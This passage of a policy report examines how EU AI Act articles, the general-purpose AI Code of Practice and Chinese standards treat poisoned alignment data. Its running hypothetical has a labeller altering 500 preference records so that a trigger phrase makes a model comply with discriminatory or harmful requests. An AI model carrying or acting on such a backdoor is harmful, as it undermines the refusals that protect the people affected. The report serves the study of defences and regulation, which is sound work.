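Article 15(5) requires the system to be resilient, and the words "where appropriate" qualify only which measures the provider needs. Nolte and colleagues explain that these depend on the system's purpose, its risks and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Act also allows some risk to remain after a provider has taken reasonable measures. This is sensible because nobody can anticipate every attack, but it leaves much of the initial decision about measures to the provider.

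The state of the art is a weak guide here because the available detectors, such as the guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tested, perform so badly. A provider could reasonably conclude that buying one would achieve little, but it would have a weaker case for doing nothing, since it can keep the data, record who changed it and test the model after each stage of training without a good detector. The article does not specify any of these steps.

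The Act also sets a lower standard for attacks than for accidents, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because providers have more control over their own mistakes than over outsiders. That makes sense when a stranger attacks a finished product, but it is less persuasive for purchased alignment data, because the provider chooses the supplier and can decide what checks to demand before paying.

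Providers may also be able to show compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, treats a high-risk system that meets those requirements as also meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but only to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers what Article 15 requires. A declaration about software updates and passwords should not count as evidence about training data, but a regulator would have to read it carefully to notice the omission.

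### The model underneath the system

Articles 10 and 15 apply to the high-risk system, but the alignment data was often used to train an underlying general-purpose model made by a different company. That company has separate duties under the Act. The system's provider usually receives only the model's weights or access to the model, so it cannot search the preference data for poisoned records.

It is unclear whether Article 10 covers those records. It applies to systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data". Language models are trained this way, so one could argue that their training data must meet the quality standard no matter who collected it. A provider would then be responsible for data it cannot inspect. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) cites, alongside Article 10, a recital saying that providers should be able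 to access high-quality datasets. But the recital is a statement of policy and does not give a provider the right to open another company's files.

However, under paragraph 6, Article 10 applies only to testing data if the provider develops the system without techniques that involve training models. A company that buys access to a finished model and writes instructions for it does no training of its own, so it could claim this exemption. But paragraph 6 may be meant only for systems that contain no trained model, such as software that follows fixed rules. The wording can support either reading, so it is unclear whether the provider must answer for the model's alignment data or only for its own test set.

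Article 15(5) covers more, because it requires the finished system to be resilient wherever the weakness came from. If the provider fine-tunes a purchased model, that model is a pre-trained component used in training, and a backdoor in it fits the Act's definition of model poisoning. The definition fits less well if the provider does no fine-tuning. But the article also lists "model flaws", which Nolte and colleagues interpret as flaws that let someone exploit weaknesses specific to AI. An inherited backdoor seems to qualify.

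Even so, a provider can have a duty to make its system resilient without knowing what is in the data. The provider can test the model, restrict what users can ask it to do, and seek assurances from the model's developer, including through the supplier agreements in Article 25, but none of these measures can replace examining the records.

The problem is much smaller when one company makes both the model and the system, since it can inspect its own data. The 2026 amendment also simplifies supervision in that case. With some exceptions, the European AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, will also supervise the system. This applies even if the model and the system come from separate companies in the same group.

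### When the duties begin

The amendment is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. It moved the start date for listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The reasons given in the preamble are delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

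The Commission had proposed making the start date depend on whether the standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin on schedule even if the standards are late again, unless the EU changes the law a second time.

A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design.

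### What the draft standards contain

Articles 10 and 15 are general, so much of the practical detail will come from harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but a provider that follows one is legally presumed to have met the requirement it covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

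The dataset standard, prEN 18284, is the closest to Article 10. Its scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, covers representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness but does not mention poisoning. However, Davenport, who leads the group writing the standard, presented an outline of the working draft in June 2025 that had one section on poisoned data and another on poisoned annotations. This suggests that the drafters regarded a poisoned label as a data quality problem, at least at that stage. But each section cross-referenced cybersecurity, and a later draft could keep only the cross-reference.

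The cybersecurity standard is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a May 2026 draft of prEN 18282, written to support Article 15(5). It has a clause on data poisoning, with separate parts on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. It also has a similar clause on model poisoning and another on testing resistance to poisoning. The draft defines fine-tuning data as a kind of training data, so a provider following it would have to protect that data as well as the original web text. Its stated scope includes organisational as well as technical solutions, which partly makes up for the omission in Article 15(5), but its recommended organisational controls are in a non-binding annex.

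The draft still gives providers considerable freedom. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, they can use another measure and justify it in their technical documentation. The draft also states that it does not replace the data governance requirements. The dataset standard may leave poisoning to the cybersecurity standard, which may in turn leave routine data handling to the dataset standard. A provider could then follow both and still have no reliable way to trace 500 altered labels to one worker. The detailed clauses in prEN 18282 make this less likely, but the outcome depends on the final texts.

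Germany's public consultation on prEN 18282 ran until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that allows a draft to skip the formal vote if it does well at this stage. In that case, comments from the consultation are left for the next version. If someone pointed out a weakness in the poisoning clauses this summer, the first published standard might not correct it.

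### A recruitment tool built on the poisoned model

Suppose a software company uses the poisoned model from the hypothetical case to build a tool that summarises job applications and recommends whom to interview. Recruiters can give it instructions in plain language. The tool refuses if a recruiter asks it to leave out women who might soon have children, but it complies if the same request happens to contain the trigger phrase.

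Recruitment is a listed use, so the company will have to comply with both articles once the duties start. If it only wrote instructions for a purchased model, it may argue that Article 10 covers only its test data, which could be 2,000 past applications, accurately labelled and representative of the people who apply. The company could check for bias by comparing how often the tool recommends men and women, and find no difference because none of the test instructions contained the phrase. If it also fine-tuned the model on its own hiring records, Article 10 would cover those too, but they are clean, and the 500 poisoned records are in the model developer's files.

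The company has a harder case under Article 15(5) because the finished tool does have a backdoor. The company could not have found the poisoned records, but it could have limited the damage. For example, it could have had recruiters choose criteria from a fixed list instead of typing instructions, or used a filter that doesn't rely on the poisoned model to block discriminatory requests before they reach it. These measures are cheap and work without knowledge of the trigger, so a regulator could fairly consider them appropriate for a tool that affects people's jobs.

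If the model's developer also sold the recruitment tool, Article 10 would much more clearly apply to all 100,000 purchased preference records. The developer would need to document the supplier and the labelling process, and whether it had broken the rules could depend on whether a sabotaged label counts as an error. It would also have to explain its defences under Article 15(5). If it could not say which worker wrote which label, it would struggle to show that it had any real means of responding to poisoned data.

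These duties are not yet enforceable for a tool on sale in December 2026. If the company sold its first copy before 2 December 2027 and left the design unchanged, it could keep selling the tool after that date without complying with either article. Discovering the backdoor would not in itself end this exemption, but replacing the poisoned model with a clean one might, if the authorities considered the replacement a significant change to the design.

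## The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The company that built the recruitment tool could not examine the 500 altered records because they were in the model developer's files. The EU AI Act has separate rules for that developer, which cover general-purpose models. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules.

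Neither of the AI Act's two main articles on general-purpose models, 53 and 55, mentions data poisoning. The closest provision is one line in a voluntary code of practice, under which developers of the most advanced models check their training data for signs of tampering. The Act requires developers to document their training data, including alignment data, but in too little detail to trace a poisoned batch.

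### Which companies the rules cover

A model's legal category depends mainly on how much computation went into training it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the thresholds in floating point operations, single steps of arithmetic. A model that can generate language, images or video usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, roughly what developers use for a model with a billion parameters. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable and poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. The Commission can also place a model in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

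The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model openly under a free licence is exempt from the first two, unless the model has systemic risk.

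*Article 55* adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. Fines became possible on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now also demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures.

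The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million. But the infringement must be intentional or negligent, so a developer could not be fined just because a saboteur had altered its data. The Commission would have to show that the developer had a duty to guard against this and was at least careless about it.

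### Who signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help providers show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must persuade the Commission that its own way of meeting them is adequate.

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

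Not all signatories have agreed to check their data for tampering, because that check is in the Safety and Security chapter, which is relevant only to the few providers whose models have systemic risk.

### Whether the cybersecurity duty includes poisoning

Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but doesn't mention training data. The preamble, as quoted on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, lists "cyberattacks" and "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats, and suggests securing "data sets" as well as model weights, algorithms and servers. Nolte and colleagues infer that "cyberattacks" includes the AI-specific attacks listed in Article 15, which include data poisoning.

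This reading is sensible, because otherwise the Act would require a recruitment tool to resist poisoning but not the far more capable model underneath it. Still, a provider could argue that the recital is about keeping datasets secret, and that a labeller who enters false judgements through the normal interface has not carried out a cyberattack. In the hypothetical case, the records were poisoned before they reached the developer, so encryption and passwords would have protected the poisoned version.

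Nolte and colleagues also observe that Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, while Article 15 requires an "appropriate" one. In ordinary English, "adequate" could mean a lower standard. But the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use the same word in both articles, so the difference may be an accident of the English text.

The Act requires high-risk systems to withstand accidental faults, but it has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. Under Article 55, a provider probably has to consider the 500 sabotaged labels, but it has no explicit duty to deal with the almost 5,000 honest mistakes around them. This is almost the reverse of Article 10, which covers data quality but does not mention attackers.

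The duty to reduce systemic risks may be a better legal basis, because it covers risks that arise while a provider is developing the model. Whether it applies would depend on what the poisoned data makes the model do. The Code names four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A backdoor that unlocks instructions for making a nerve agent clearly creates one of these risks, but one that makes a model recommend a particular carmaker probably does not, even though an attacker could plant it in the same way.

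### The line about tampering

The most direct provision is in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*. Under Commitment 6, signatories decide which attackers they need to protect against and then adopt the security measures in Appendix 4. One aim of Appendix 4.4, on insider threats, is to reduce the risk of sabotage to model training and use by "checking training data for indications of tampering".

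The chapter also mentions poisoning in Measure 3.1, on gathering background information about risks. The measure lists a review of training data for "data poisoning or tampering" as one of eight example methods, along with web searches and literature reviews, and signatories are free to use others. Under Appendix 4.4, which is stricter, a signatory that does not check its data must use another measure that achieves the same aim and justify this choice in the Model Report it gives to the AI Office.

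The general wording of Commitment 6 does not clearly cover poisoning. Its stated purpose is to control systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". A hired labeller has not stolen or released anything, and had permission to open the records. A provider could therefore argue that the tampering check covers only people who break into the data. However, the appendix explicitly refers to sabotage, and the Code requires signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk. It would also be odd for the general wording to override the one measure written for sabotage.

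Commitment 6 also does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since there is no need to steal a model when a better one can be downloaded, but not for sabotage, because a stronger model elsewhere doesn't protect the people who use a poisoned one. As downloadable models improve, more closed models will qualify, and their developers will no longer have to make the check under Commitment 6. The Code also doesn't specify how to compare two models when each is better at different tasks.

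### What counts as a check

The Code does not specify how to check the data, how much of it to check, or what result is good enough. It is much more precise about protecting a model's parameters. Signatories must encrypt these to at least 256-bit security, or use an equivalent measure, and review who has access to them at least every six months.

A signatory could therefore satisfy the wording in very different ways. It could compare the purchased file with a digital fingerprint taken on delivery, which would reveal later changes but not the 500 records altered before delivery. It could run the data through a guardrail model, though the ones Boisvert and colleagues tested caught very little. Or it could search the complete merged dataset for patterns linked to particular workers. Only the last check has much chance of exposing the labeller in the hypothetical case.

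The AI Office could insist on more than a token check. According to the preamble to the safety chapter, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond best practice. The lack of reliable detectors weakens that standard, as it does under Article 15, so the AI Office would have a stronger case if it asked for basic records and tests.

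Public descriptions of how signatories carry out the check are hard to find, and the Code doesn't require them. The AI Office receives the Model Report, which has to describe every security measure, but the public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories can remove details that would weaken their security, which is reasonable because knowing exactly what a filter looks for would help an attacker. But this limited disclosure also means that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer searches every record or only a small sample.

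### Whether a contractor's worker is an insider

The tampering check is listed among protections against insiders, so it matters whether the labeller counts as an insider. Samwald and colleagues define insider threats as hostile operations by people or AI systems "with access to sensitive organisational resources". Their examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company.

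The labeller works for a supplier and may never have had an account on the developer's systems. The human examples are all people within the target organisation, which suggests a narrow definition. But the list of examples is not exhaustive, and being able to write records that will shape a model's behaviour is arguably access to a sensitive resource. That argument is stronger if the labeller used the developer's own interface to talk to an unreleased model.

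Another measure in Appendix 4.4 calls for background checks on "employees and contractors", so the drafters evidently counted contractors as potential insiders. But the checks cover only people who could gain access to unreleased model parameters or to the systems that control such access. A labeller who writes preference records usually has no such access, so the developer can comply without knowing who the labeller is.

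If the labeller is not an insider, the Code's main definition of an outside attacker does not fit either. It describes an operation with the resources of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the target, whereas the labeller could be a single worker with a grievance and a labelling account. Signatories must also consider "other expected threat actors", which could include a dishonest labeller, but only if the signatory expects one.

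The definition may matter less in practice than it seems to, because the measure is to check training data, and a thorough search would find suspicious records whether an employee, a contractor or a stranger had written them. It becomes important if a developer uses it to decide which data to check. The developer might check files that its own staff can edit and leave out purchased datasets, public datasets and user ratings, which are the easiest for outsiders to poison.

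### Protecting the safety training itself

Commitment 5 covers safety measures and does not exempt models weaker than a downloadable one. Under Measure 5.1, signatories must use appropriate safety measures robust enough to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Its examples include filtering and cleaning training data that might give the model "undesirable" tendencies, such as writing out reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

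Such a filter could remove some poison, perhaps including many of the 500 altered records, even if no one suspected sabotage. But filtering is optional, and it would probably miss poison that looks harmless, such as Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers.

Another example in Measure 5.1 may be more useful. Samwald and colleagues count fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as a safety measure. Someone who poisons the refusal data is therefore attacking a safety measure, and signatories have firmer duties about such attacks. When they assess a model before release, they must consider whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted their safety measures. They must also leave a safety margin for this possibility when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

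This is probably the best argument that the Code covers poisoned alignment data even where Commitment 6 does not apply. The question becomes whether the safety training still works, rather than who altered the file. The argument also matters in practice, because testers must receive relevant training data where appropriate, as well as access to the model's internal workings. They could search the preference records for repeated phrases and try those phrases as triggers.

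However, the duty covers only systemic risks, and the Code does not specifically require testers to look for backdoors. A signatory could run thousands of ordinary attacks, find that the model still refuses harmful requests, and reasonably believe it had done enough.

### What developers must document

The documentation rules apply to all general-purpose models except those covered by the exemption for open models. Annex XI requires providers to record the type and origin of their data, how they obtained, selected and cleaned it, and any measures to detect "the unsuitability of data sources". Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable.

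The Code's transparency chapter turns these requirements into the *Model Documentation Form*. The form clearly covers post-training, since its sample answer about the training process describes a model trained on human preferences. In another field, providers describe the methods and resources they used to annotate data, with a recommended length of 300 words. A provider could use that space to explain who labelled the preference records and how it checked their work. It could also write only that professional contractors labelled the data according to detailed instructions, which would be accurate but of little help to an investigator.

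The field on unsuitable sources is the most relevant to poisoning. Its examples are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data the provider may not lawfully use. The list is open-ended, so a provider could add sabotage. But all the examples concern material that is unlawful to have or use, and a false preference label is legal. The form also covers methods "if any", so a provider that has none can leave the field almost empty and still complete it correctly.

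Most of this information does not reach the companies that build on the model. They receive a description of how the provider cleaned the data and ticked boxes showing where it came from, such as web crawling, user data or private datasets from third parties. The details about annotation and unsuitable sources go only to the authorities, and only when the AI Office requests them. The recruitment company would learn that the model's developer had used private datasets, but the form would not help it judge whether anyone had checked them for tampering.

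The Code requires signatories to keep their documentation of safety measures for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The requirement covers descriptions, not the datasets, so a developer could delete its preference records after training and still have complete documentation.

### What the public summary reveals

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary providers must publish has to cover "all stages of the model training", explicitly including alignment and fine-tuning. The summary must therefore cover alignment data, but what the public learns about that data depends on how the developer obtained it.

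| Alignment data | Heading in the template | What the provider has to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Preference records bought ready-made | Private datasets from third parties | The dataset's name if it is publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Labelling that the provider commissioned | Other sources of data | A description in the provider's own words |
| Judgements made by another model | Synthetic data | The model's name if it is on the market, otherwise information about it |
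| Ratings from users | User data | The services that collected the data |
| A free public dataset | Publicly available datasets | The name and a link if the dataset is large, otherwise a general description |

None of these headings requires the provider to name the company that supplied the labellers. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 names no supplier, which is consistent with the template on this point.

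Providers can leave even public preference datasets unnamed if they aren't large. A dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text, that the provider used. If a provider trained on a trillion tokens of public text, a dataset would need more than 30 billion tokens to qualify. Even at 1,000 tokens per comparison, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset would have only about 160 million, less than a hundredth of that.

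The template suits its main purpose of helping copyright holders and others enforce their rights, since the amount of material is a reasonable guide to its importance for them. But a few hundred records of alignment data may change how a model behaves, so their importance can't be judged by their amount. The summary also gives the total size of the text data only as one of three broad ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so readers cannot tell how much of it was alignment data.

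Publishing suppliers' names would show saboteurs where to apply for work. A confidential list for the AI Office would avoid this problem and still let officials warn a compromised supplier's other customers. Under the current form, the AI Office can already request a description of how the provider obtained and annotated its data, but the provider does not have to name its suppliers.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

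Many companies fine-tune someone else's model on their own alignment data. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), such a company takes on a provider's duties if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical indicator is whether the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

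Alignment fine-tuning normally uses far less than this. A common approximation for the computation needed is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The number of parameters stays the same when a company fine-tunes a whole model, so the comparison depends on the amount of data. Suppose the original developer used 10 trillion tokens, and the company fine-tunes on 100,000 preference records of 1,000 tokens each. That is 100 million tokens, or 0.001% of the original amount. Preference training needs some extra computation and may involve several passes over the data, but even a tenfold increase would bring the total to only 0.01%. To exceed a third of the original computation, the company would need about 33,000 datasets of that size.

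If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original training took, it uses a fixed limit of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for other models. By the formula above, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 operations, which is about 1/800 of the lower limit.

Reinforcement learning could come closer to the threshold, because the model generates many answers during training and each one takes computation. A well-funded company might eventually exceed the threshold this way, but the European Commission expects that companies that modify a model will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

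A high threshold is reasonable because, without one, a small business that adapted a chatbot to its own products could face the same paperwork as the company that built the model. But computation is a poor measure of alignment data's effect on a model. The 500 altered records in this example total half a million tokens and could undo a model's refusals under the right conditions, while billions of tokens of ordinary company documents might leave them intact.

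A regulator could argue that the underlying test matters more than the one-third figure, because removing a model's refusals may significantly increase its systemic risk even if it takes very little computation. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company well below the threshold has little reason to expect enforcement action.

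If fine-tuning does make a company a provider, it only has to document the changes it made and the new data it used. Its documentation would then be almost entirely about alignment data, which would otherwise get a few lines in an account of trillions of tokens. Such a record would help after a poisoning attack, but most companies that fine-tune will never have to produce one.

Below the threshold, the company has no duties under Article 53 or 55 for its fine-tuning data. The original developer is not responsible for that data either, unless the company was working on the developer's behalf. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, as Souly and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, it is less clear who has modified the model, because the customer chooses the data but the developer keeps control of the model.

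Suppose the company that bought the 100,000 preference records was adapting an existing model into a general chatbot. The rules for general-purpose models would not require it to check the records, document them or mention them in a public summary. Articles 10 and 15 would eventually apply if it sold the chatbot for recruitment or another high-risk use. But if it sold the chatbot for everyday questions, neither set of rules would require it to look for the 500 altered records.

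## China's training data standards and its campaign against data poisoning

Chinese regulation mainly targets public chatbots, some of which fall outside both sets of EU rules. Chinese standards also cover labelling in more detail than EU law does, including exams for labellers and review of safety-related records by a second person. But their drafters mostly wanted to keep illegal or politically unacceptable content out of models. The clearest binding duty to prevent data poisoning applies only to AI companions and similar services.

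### The 2023 interim measures

China's basic rules for chatbots are the interim measures on generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*). They took effect on 15 August 2023, according to the lawyer Chen (2023) in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》的五大要点解读*. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public is exempt.

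Article 7 covers both pre-training and later training. Providers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and personal information, and take effective steps to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 8 requires providers to write clear and workable labelling rules, train their labellers, assess the quality of the labels and check a sample for accuracy.

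Neither article mentions deliberate manipulation. A sabotaged preference label is inaccurate, so the spot checks arguably cover it, much as Article 10 of the EU AI Act arguably treats it as an error. But the measures don't specify how many labels to check or how many may be wrong. Those details are in national standards.

### What the standards require of suppliers and labellers

Three standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation took effect on 1 November 2025. *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), GB/T 45652, covers pre-training and fine-tuning data. *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025), GB/T 45674, covers data annotation, which includes writing example answers and ranking answers by preference.

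Under the services standard, a data source can be a website, an open dataset or a data supplier. Providers must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They may not use purchased data without a contract, the supplier's commitments on the data's origin, quality and safety, and evidence supporting those commitments. The EU AI Act has no explicit ban of this kind.

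The annotation standard applies to whoever organises the labelling, so it covers suppliers directly. Labellers must pass an exam before they start and retake it periodically. Nobody may both label and review the same task, and separate staff settle disagreements and supervise the work. The labelling platform must log who did what and when. For each corrected label, the record must show the old and new versions and who made each. The standard does not call for background checks on labellers.

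The amount of checking depends on what the labels are for. "Functional" data trains a model to do tasks, while "safety" data trains it to respond safely to risky requests. The table combines the main numerical tests from the three standards.

| What the provider or supplier checks | How much | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source | A random sample of unspecified size | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
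| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% | At least 98% acceptable |
| Functional labels | A sample of unspecified size from every batch | Relabel the batch if content is inaccurate, discard it if content is illegal or harmful |
| Safety labels | Every record, by at least one reviewer | Discard the batch if more than 5% of safety records fail |
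| The model's answers | At least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's refusals | At least 300 questions it should refuse | At least 95% refused |

Under the services standard, a model's answer is "acceptable" if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The risks include inciting the overthrow of the state, discrimination, copyright infringement, and serious inaccuracy in fields such as medicine. The list does not include sabotage of the training data.

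### Where the standards mention poisoning and backdoors

The annotation standard lists data poisoning as one of the key security problems in labelling, alongside theft, leaks and risky output, but its assessment methods include no test for poisoning.

The training data standard is more specific. It recommends that providers test their data for poison and repair or remove what they find. It describes one attack that uses many mislabelled or irrelevant records to make a model worse overall, and another that uses records with a particular feature to cause wrong outputs for particular inputs. The second description fits the 500 altered records in the hypothetical case, which all contain the same phrase. But the clause uses the Chinese word for "should" instead of "shall", and it is optional in the assessment, so a provider that never looks for poison can still pass.

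Some of the standard's firm requirements could help indirectly. Providers must keep training batches separate and label them so that the contents are traceable. When they collect fine-tuning data for a specialised field, they must identify and deal with "fabricated or tampered" content. The second requirement would probably cover a purchased set of medical answers, but preference data for a general assistant is harder to describe as specialised.

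The services standard requires providers to check their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning the model again, though it does not use the word "poisoning". This requirement is stricter than the EU's Code of Practice, which does not specifically require such a search. However, the standard sets no method or frequency, and its suggested assessment covers only a technical plan and records of the checks. Because current detectors are unreliable, a provider with complete paperwork could still have a backdoor in its model.

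### Whether companies have to comply

Standards labelled "GB/T" are recommended, not mandatory. Still, a developer that wants to launch a public chatbot has a strong reason to follow the services standard. The interim measures require a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and the standard supports this process, according to its introduction.

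The pressure to follow the other two standards is weaker, because the introduction only suggests using them alongside the services standard. One of these two contains the most detailed description of poisoning, in an optional clause.

Compliance may also be superficial. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the services standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The translation's introductory note says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese developers face intense competition and release new models so quickly.

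China's measures on human-like AI, which are binding and took effect on 15 July 2026, go further. Article 11, as translated into Japanese in the law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires providers to prevent data poisoning and tampering in both pre-training and fine-tuning data. Providers must also check training data routinely and assess the safety of any synthetic data they use. Article 11 already applies, unlike the duty to resist poisoning in Article 15 of the EU AI Act.

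The measures cover only services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education tools unless these involve such interaction. A provider that trained a companion on the 500 altered records could have broken Article 11, but one that used them for a homework helper would face only the general duties on data quality and labelling, plus the standards.

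Penalties in other laws apply first. If there are none, regulators can order the provider to fix the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and add a fine. The maximum fine, 200,000 yuan (roughly €25,000), applies only if someone's life or health has been harmed. For a large company, losing the service would matter far more than the fine.

### What the 2026 campaign punished

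On 30 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI applications. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) reports that the first phase targeted data poisoning, as well as unfiled models, weak security reviews, unsafe training data practices and poor labelling of AI-generated content.

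The campaign notice, in an English version from GMT8 Press, defines AI data poisoning broadly to include tampering with training data, forging authoritative data, and malicious marketing through generative engine optimisation (GEO). GEO means publishing web content to influence chatbots' answers. Under this definition, altering 500 preference records is clearly data poisoning.

The published results do not mention any such case. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), released on 6 July, reports action against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, and the removal of nine open-source datasets. It does not give a separate figure for poisoning or explain what was wrong with the datasets.

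The same announcement describes some preventive work. Officials in Jiangsu province opened a channel where the public could report data poisoning and four other kinds of violation. In Zhejiang, the regulator's local office organised corrective work that covered poisoning and included frequent retesting of models. The developer DeepSeek added anomaly-detection software to its data collection and preparation, to stop malicious samples from secretly manipulating its models. The regulator did not report any findings from this work.

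The second phase was about content and impersonation. In September, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reported action against another 49,000 accounts and published seven groups of example cases. These included fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities and disturbing videos involving children, but not data poisoning. The lack of poisoning cases in July was more surprising, since poisoning was a priority of the first phase. The regulator may have dealt with poisoning cases privately, but companies have no published example of how officials would treat a dishonest labeller.

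### Planted web pages and tampered preferences

Public debate about data poisoning in China is mostly about generative engine optimization (GEO). The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes marketing firms that got chatbots to recommend fictitious or low-quality products. *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, a trade commentary from datayuan, explains how the business works. A brand hires a GEO firm, which mass-produces articles with AI and human writers. Paid posters then spread the articles across many accounts, because chatbots tend to treat frequently repeated claims as more credible.

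Planted web pages can manipulate a chatbot's answers without changing the model. As datayuan points out, any chatbot with web search switched on is exposed, because it reads the pages when it answers a question. Removing the pages or blocking the websites can stop this, but it won't repair a model if the content has already entered its training data or someone has tampered with its preference data.

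The legal tools also differ. Among the rules against GEO, datayuan cites official guidelines that require AI-generated advertisements to be clearly labeled. These guidelines suit covert marketing but not false preference labels, which are not advertisements.

Some commentators recognise both problems. *治理“AI污染”要防管结合* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, counts both fake web pages and hidden backdoors as "AI poisoning". It acknowledges that standards, liability rules and methods of supervision are still developing, and calls for stricter screening and labelling, better traceability and penalties for offenders. But its examples for individual users are about misleading shopping recommendations and medical advice, not dishonest labellers.

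### Which checks might have caught the labeller

The full review of safety labels is the check most likely to expose the worker in the hypothetical case. Each altered record contains a harmful request, so the supplier should classify it as safety data. The annotation standard prohibits risky content in the preferred answer of such a record and requires someone other than the labeller to approve the record. An attentive reviewer would notice that the preferred answer complies with the harmful request.

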